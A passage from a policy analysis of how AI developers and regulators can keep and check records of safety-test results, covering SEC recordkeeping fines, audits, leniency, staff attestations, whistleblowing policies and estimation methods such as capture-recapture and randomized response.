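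These cases show that a regulator can punish an organisation for missing records without proving that the organisation was hiding anything. The duty to keep records is clear, and the practice was so common that investigators could find violations by checking a limited number of phones. In the model's terms, both the sanction and the chance of discovery were high.

It is much less clear whether behaviour changed. Many firms bought archiving software, rewrote their policies and hired compliance consultants, often as a condition of settling. But nobody has a reliable count of unrecorded messages before and after the fines, and a firm that finds more violations may only be searching harder. The SEC was still bringing cases three years after the first one, but many of the later cases concerned messages from before the big fines of 2022, so they don't necessarily show that deterrence failed. Some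 staff may also have switched to talking in person, which leaves no messages to preserve.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected in 2024 that even a firm making serious efforts could not comply perfectly with a rule that covers every business message. The objection is reasonable for a rule that broad, but it would be weaker against a duty to log the opening of restricted files, because software can do that automatically.

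AI developers have no equivalent general duty to keep staff messages about safety tests. The Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments. But managers could probably discuss a failed test in disappearing messages and record only their final decision. An investigator would then know that the managers had released the model, but not whether anyone had argued against it.

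### Changing the incentives

One remedy is to separate the people who keep a record from the people it concerns. Under the Code, the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also be responsible for research or products, though the requirement is lighter for smaller companies. The developer in the invented example could give its access log and insider list to someone outside both the evaluation team and the launch team. That person's bonus would not depend on the launch, so they would gain nothing from a missing name. However, they would report to the same chief executive and would still need the meeting's organiser to tell them who was there, so separation protects the insider list less well than the access log, which software writes.

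Audits make discovery more likely, especially when an organisation falsifies records repeatedly. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 entries, chosen at random, and can recognise a false one. She has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false entry if there are 20, but only a 5% chance if there is one. In the model above, a 5% chance of discovery is just enough to deter falsification when the sanction is $15 million, and far too low when it is $1 million. The auditor can recognise a false entry only if she has something to compare it with, such as the calendar invitation for the launch meeting.

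Illinois tries to keep auditors independent. Under the bill, they cannot have a financial interest in the developer apart from their fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see it. If an auditor found that half the entries in a log were missing, and the developer had grounds to redact that finding from the public version, it could stay in the developer's files.

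Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which also relies on auditors. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In the model, the only penalty for a company that breaks it is embarrassment.

As far as outsiders can tell, the signatories have only partly carried out the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in outside evaluators, but both had promised to do so before they signed. An evaluator who studies a model's risks doesn't necessarily check whether the company's records are true. It isn't clear from public accounts whether any of the six companies has had its records audited under the accord.

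Penalties for missing records, like the SEC's, would remove the advantage of writing nothing down, but they work only if the law specifies which records must exist. A rule requiring a log entry each time someone opens a restricted result would be clear enough, and an auditor could test compliance by opening a few files and checking for the entries. But a developer could then reduce its exposure to penalties by restricting fewer results, so the rule would also have to specify which results developers must restrict, such as those containing working exploits.

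Leniency addresses a different problem, that of a company discovering that an old record is wrong. If the company stays silent, it can expect to pay aF on average, the chance of discovery multiplied by the full sanction. When that chance is 5%, a selfish company will confess only if the regulator reduces the fine by at least 95%. A discount of a third would have almost no effect unless discovery was already likely.

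In September 2024, the SEC charged the investment bank Qatalyst Partners over unrecorded messages but imposed no fine, because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem. In January 2025, PJT Partners, which had also reported itself, paid $600,000, while several other firms in the same group of settlements paid more than $8 million each. The firms differed in other ways, so the difference in fines isn't an exact measure of the discount for self-reporting. It also doesn't show how many other firms failed to report their violations.

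If companies were never penalised for errors they admitted, they could keep careless records and correct them only when a journalist asked. A regulator should therefore offer leniency only for corrections made before anyone outside the company starts asking. The company must also keep the original entry visible. If the analyst in the invented example first reports that she learned the result on November 3 and later remembers that it was November 2, the company should add a new entry with the date of the change and the reason for it, and keep the old entry beside it.

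## What staff reports add, and what they miss

The analyst who changed her date from November 3 to November 2 relied on memory. No system recorded when she understood what the transcripts meant, so the company can only ask her and decide how much to believe her answer.

Staff make three kinds of report. In an attestation, an employee makes a statement about her own access, knowledge or trades, for example that she sold no shares while she knew an evaluation's result. In an admission, she tells the company about her own mistake, such as emailing the evaluation report to the wrong address. She can also report what a colleague or the company has done, for example that a manager asked for a softer conclusion.

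Poor memory mostly makes attestations less reliable, because people often sign them weeks later, about things that seemed unimportant at the time. Fear mostly suppresses admissions. An engineer who sent an email to the wrong address may lose her job if she admits it, and loses nothing by keeping quiet if nobody has noticed. Loyalty leads people to protect their colleagues, and also the company if they believe in its mission or own its shares. Self-interest leads an employee who traded on a result to deny having known it, and may lead one who wants a rival's job to exaggerate what the rival did.

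Unclear questions distort all three kinds. Suppose the company asks its 3,000 staff whether they know the result of R-0417. The product manager heard at the launch meeting that the model had failed, but if she has never seen that number, she will truthfully answer no. If the company instead asks whether they know that the model failed its cyber test, it reveals the result to everyone it asks. It can therefore ask the plain question only after the news is public, on November 20 in the example, and people must then remember whether they already knew on November 19. Poorly chosen answer options can also make a report unclear, as they did in Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

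### Checking reports against other records

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of what an AI developer's staff say they opened with what its logs show. The best evidence on memory comes from research on phones and social media. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies...*, combined studies that recorded people's use with software and also asked them about it. Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants, the correlation between the two measures was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in what people reported therefore accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the differences in what the software logged.

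Parry and colleagues also compared the average report with the average logged figure in 49 cases. The average report was within 5% of the logged average in three cases, too high in 23 and too low in 23. One person's answer will usually be less accurate than a group's average, because individual errors partly cancel out in the average. A developer can't correct its staff's answers by a fixed percentage, because it doesn't know whether they are too high or too low.

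Employees asked how many restricted files they opened in October have much the same trouble as people estimating their phone use, because the events are frequent and alike. They should remember one striking fact better, such as whether they knew that a model had failed. However, people in phone studies rarely risk their jobs by answering, so those studies probably understate the error in answers about misconduct.

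People seem to report their behavior more accurately when asked sooner. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* tracked the phones of 495 adolescents and logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents' own estimates averaged 1.44 hours when they were asked about the past year and 1.63 hours when they were asked just after the tracking period. Only the averages match closely, so individual estimates may still have been far off. A developer that wants to know who discussed a result should still ask that week rather than on an annual form.

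Hospitals provide evidence on how often staff report problems, whether their own or other people's. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Doctors had reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, looking for harm caused by their care. The inspector general then asked the 189 hospitals involved whether staff had reported each event. Staff had reported about 14% of the events. They had not considered roughly 60% of all the events reportable, and another quarter were of a kind they usually reported but had not reported this time.

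Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) found an even larger gap at three American hospitals. Reviewers searched 795 patients' records for signs of trouble, such as a prescription for an antidote, and found 354 harmful events. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. Reviewers can disagree about what counts as harm, and many of the events were minor, but no plausible error in the record review would explain a gap that large.

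The inspector general's 60% is the most useful figure for AI developers. Fear can't explain why someone fails to report an event she doesn't recognise as an incident. An engineer who notices that a test environment can reach the internet may treat it as a nuisance and fix it without telling anyone. A developer can reduce this problem with little effort by publishing a list of examples. But it can't assume its own rate would be 14%, because nurses have fairly settled ideas of what counts as harm to a patient, while AI developers are still working out what counts as a serious incident in a test.

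Doctors' declarations of payments from industry are closest to attestations about trades, because the person who signs has a financial reason to leave something out. American drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the figures in a database called Open Payments. *Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians* (Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 studies that compared declarations with independent records, mostly Open Payments. On average, 66% of authors had failed to declare something, but the average means little because individual studies ranged from 8% to 99%.

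Studies of particular groups are easier to interpret. *How accurate are conflict of interest disclosures in high impact journals* (The Publication Plan, 2022) summarises a study by Baraldi and colleagues on authors in two leading medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* and *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* cover surgeons' conferences, and *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers research on a surgical implant.

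| Authors | Had recorded payments | Declared none of them |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM and JAMA | 106 | 33 (31%), and another 53 left some out |
| SAGES meetings, 2023 and 2024 | 165 | 82 (50%) |
| Another study of a surgical meeting | 73 | 37 (51%) |
| Pelvic mesh research | 149 | 121 (81%) |

The two studies on surgical meetings count only payments they class as significant, while the one on pelvic mesh includes anyone who received more than $100 in total.

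The SAGES paper reports that 88% of all 683 authors disclosed appropriately. This figure makes disclosure look better than it was, because 518 authors had no significant payment to disclose, and half of the rest declared nothing. A developer's announcement that 97% of its staff signed accurate attestations could mislead in the same way if 97% had nothing to declare. In the pelvic mesh study, 101 of the 182 authors who explicitly declared that they had no conflict had received payments, so more than half of those declarations were wrong.

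Much of this may not be dishonest. Taheri and colleagues cite a survey of 91 doctors who had not fully disclosed their payments at a conference. Of the 36 who replied, 14 said they thought the payments were unrelated to their talk, five said they had misunderstood the rules, four said they had disclosed the payments but the printed programme left them out, and two said they had forgotten. These explanations are self-reports too, and the other 55 doctors didn't reply.

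The payment studies apply fairly well to employees' reports of outside interests, such as shares in a supplier or an account on a prediction market. In both cases people have to judge what is relevant, and in the payment studies they often judged badly. The studies apply less well to reports of whether someone knows a result, because that question is simpler and an employer can punish a false answer more easily than a medical journal can.

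### What only people can supply

A company can learn some facts only from its staff, however error-prone their reports are. A log can show that a manager and an analyst opened the same draft on Tuesday and that the analyst saved a milder version on Wednesday, but not whether the manager persuaded her with a good argument or threatened her career. An engineer might also find that an attack on a model's safeguards works and tell a colleague over lunch, without saving a transcript or writing a report, so that only the two of them know the result.

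Intentions are the hardest of these facts to check. If an employee copied a report to her own laptop, only she knows whether she wanted to read it on the train or sell it. Her answer is useful, but the company should look for supporting evidence, such as a train ticket or a draft review.

Several of the anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected concern pressure and judgement. Four people told WIRED in 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's negative economic effects. Tom Cunningham, a departing researcher, wrote that his team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. In the Financial Times story about shorter safety tests, testers said they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into an earlier round of testing. A log could show how many days a test lasted, but a tester had to explain what a shorter test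 would have missed. These accounts come from one side, and a researcher who loses an argument about methods can sincerely describe it as pressure.

### Reporting a concern inside the company

Developers have only recently begun to publish their rules for such reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy, Anthropic and xAI had private ones, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since published its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

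Under that process, staff can report a possible breach, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. A report about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and keep a record of each report and its findings. The board gets a quarterly update that includes reports the company could not substantiate, so an executive can't hide a complaint from the board by rejecting it. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

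Non-disparagement clauses forbid people to criticise a company. Anthropic also promises not to use them to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

AIWI points out that the channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. An employee who thinks a Risk Report reaches the wrong conclusion, even though its authors followed every step, might have no breach to report and would then have to rely on the company's ordinary process for comments on the draft.

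OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers more subjects, but it treats misconduct differently from the others. Misconduct includes bypassing access controls, mishandling restricted data, using unapproved communication channels and leaking to the media. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

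A safety concern, such as an inadequate safeguard or a gap in testing, goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts. They ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can pass the concern to the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced an anonymous line that staff can use for either kind of report. Compliance can send them questions through it without learning who they are.

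The difference matters for an employee who believes that managers skipped a required test. The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies as misconduct. She may know that nobody ran the test but not whether anyone skipped it on purpose, which an investigation would have to find out. OpenAI could fix this by investigating every credible claim that someone skipped a required step, then deciding whether it was intentional.

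AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of its kind among frontier developers. AIWI had given OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly judging its own advice. Neither company has published how many reports it receives or how many it confirms. Outsiders would learn more from those figures than from the wording of the rules.

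### Legal protection, and where insiders went

The law also protects some staff who report concerns. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for making a disclosure, or using a contract to stop them from making one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

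If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The analyst who worked out the result of R-0417 would qualify, but the product manager probably wouldn't, even if she heard an executive at the launch meeting propose hiding the failure from the state. An older California law protects employees generally when they report a suspected violation of law, so she would have some protection if hiding the failure was illegal, but less if it was dangerous but legal.

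SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. The European Union's whistleblower rules do in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or when nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report in time. OpenAI's policy summarises these circumstances in an appendix.

In most of the 16 anonymous cases that AIWI classes as safety-related, the concern became public mainly through the press. The cases involved from one insider to more than 30. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. AIWI defines safety broadly enough to include delays in financing OpenAI's data centres, and only one case, about shortened tests, deals directly with how a developer evaluates dangerous capabilities.

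The collection can't show that most insiders prefer the press, because AIWI selected cases that had become public, usually through a journalist's reporting. If an employee raised a problem with her manager and the company fixed it, AIWI would have had no way to find out. By contrast, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites US Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three-quarters of the agency's whistleblower award recipients had first tried to raise their concerns internally. That sample is selective too, because it contains only people whose information led to a successful case. Both sets of figures are compatible with most insiders raising concerns internally first.

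### Reconciling the log with what staff report

A developer can use its staff's answers to estimate how many people knew a result without appearing in any record. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch fish, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

In the invented example, the company asks all its staff on November 20, just after the announcement, whether they had already known that the model failed. Eighty say yes. The access log names 120 people, and 60 people are in both groups. The log therefore contains 75% of those who reported knowing. If it contains the same share of everyone who knew, the total is

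120 × 80 / 60 = 160

The two records together list 140 different people (120 + 80 − 60), so about 20 people who knew the result appear in neither.

The company should first remove the nine people in the log who confirmed that they had read nothing. The estimate then falls to 111 × 80 / 60 = 148, with 17 people in neither record. The list of people at the launch meeting, which names 18 who had never opened the report, can show that some of these 17 people exist. If only 15 of the 18 said yes on November 20, the other three knew the result but are missing from both the log and the answers.

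The method assumes that people in the log are neither more nor less likely to report than anyone else who knew. This assumption fails if someone reads the result on a colleague's screen, so that she isn't in the log, and then answers no to keep it secret. Suppose 40 people do this, in addition to the 160 in the simple calculation. The log still lists 120 people, 80 still say yes and 60 are still in both groups, so the estimate is still 160, although 200 people knew. The estimate would also be 160 if 400 people did this.

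A more general formula shows how sensitive the answer is. In the simple calculation, 60 people are only in the log, 20 are only among those who reported, and 60 are in both. The number in neither is

θ × 60 × 20 / 60 = 20θ

Here θ (theta) is the odds that someone in the log reports knowing the result, divided by the same odds for someone not in the log. It equals 1 when the log and the staff reports are independent.

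| θ | People in neither record | Total who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 150 |
| 1 | 20 | 160 |
| 3 | 60 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 240 |

θ could be below 1 if people who know they are already in the log don't bother to answer. But people who avoid both records push θ up, and its value can't be estimated from the two records alone. The estimate of 160 is therefore a reasonable guide to how many careless or forgetful people the records missed, but it is poor evidence of whether anybody is hiding.

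### Amnesty, anonymous channels and random checks

The simplest improvement is to jog people's memories. Taheri and colleagues suggest that journals send authors a disclosure form already filled in from public databases, so that authors only have to confirm or dispute each payment. A developer could similarly show employee 218 that the log has a record of her opening R-0417 on November 3, then ask whether that is right and whom she told. This would also reveal errors in the log, such as someone else having used her laptop. But her answer would no longer be independent of the log, which would spoil the capture-recapture estimate, so the developer should ask her first and show her the log entry afterwards.

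An amnesty can make people less afraid to report their own mistakes. American aviation has used a limited one since the 1970s. Pilots can report an unintentional violation to NASA, which removes their names before analysing the reports. The aviation regulator generally won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence if she reports within ten days, the case involved no crime or accident, and her recent record is clean. The programme gets many reports, but nobody can tell what share of all mistakes they represent.

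A developer could make the same offer to staff who open the wrong file, send one to the wrong person or forget to add a name to the insider list. The offer should not cover selling a result or trading on it, because staff could then keep the profit and confess only if they expected to be caught. An amnesty also works only if staff trust it. After the three dismissals at OpenAI, its employees might reasonably want the terms in writing before they admit anything.

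Anonymous channels also reduce fear. They work better for reports about managers than for attestations, because the company can't compare an unsigned attestation with its log. They offer little protection when only three people were in the room. Staff also have to trust the channel, and AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies.

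A developer can build anonymity into the answers to a survey. In a variant of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each employee secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from a truthful answer. If 600 people answer whether anyone has pressed them to soften a finding, and 360 say yes, the coins account for about 300. The other 60 come from the roughly 300 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20% have felt such pressure. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the survey can reveal a widespread problem but can't find 20 people who secretly knew a result.

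Random checks are better for that. The company could randomly choose 50 people who appear in neither record and interview them about what they knew. If 20 of the 2,860 such staff knew the result, a sample drawn from all of them would have only a 30% chance of including one of the 20. If all 20 work in teams close to the test or the launch, where 460 people appear in neither record, 50 interviews in those teams would have about a 90% chance of including at least one.

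If two of those 50 knew, the company can estimate that about 18 of the 460 did. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on θ, because the company chose whom to ask. It still requires honest answers, so before each interview the interviewer should check the person's calendar and work messages from early November, under the same limits as a leak search.
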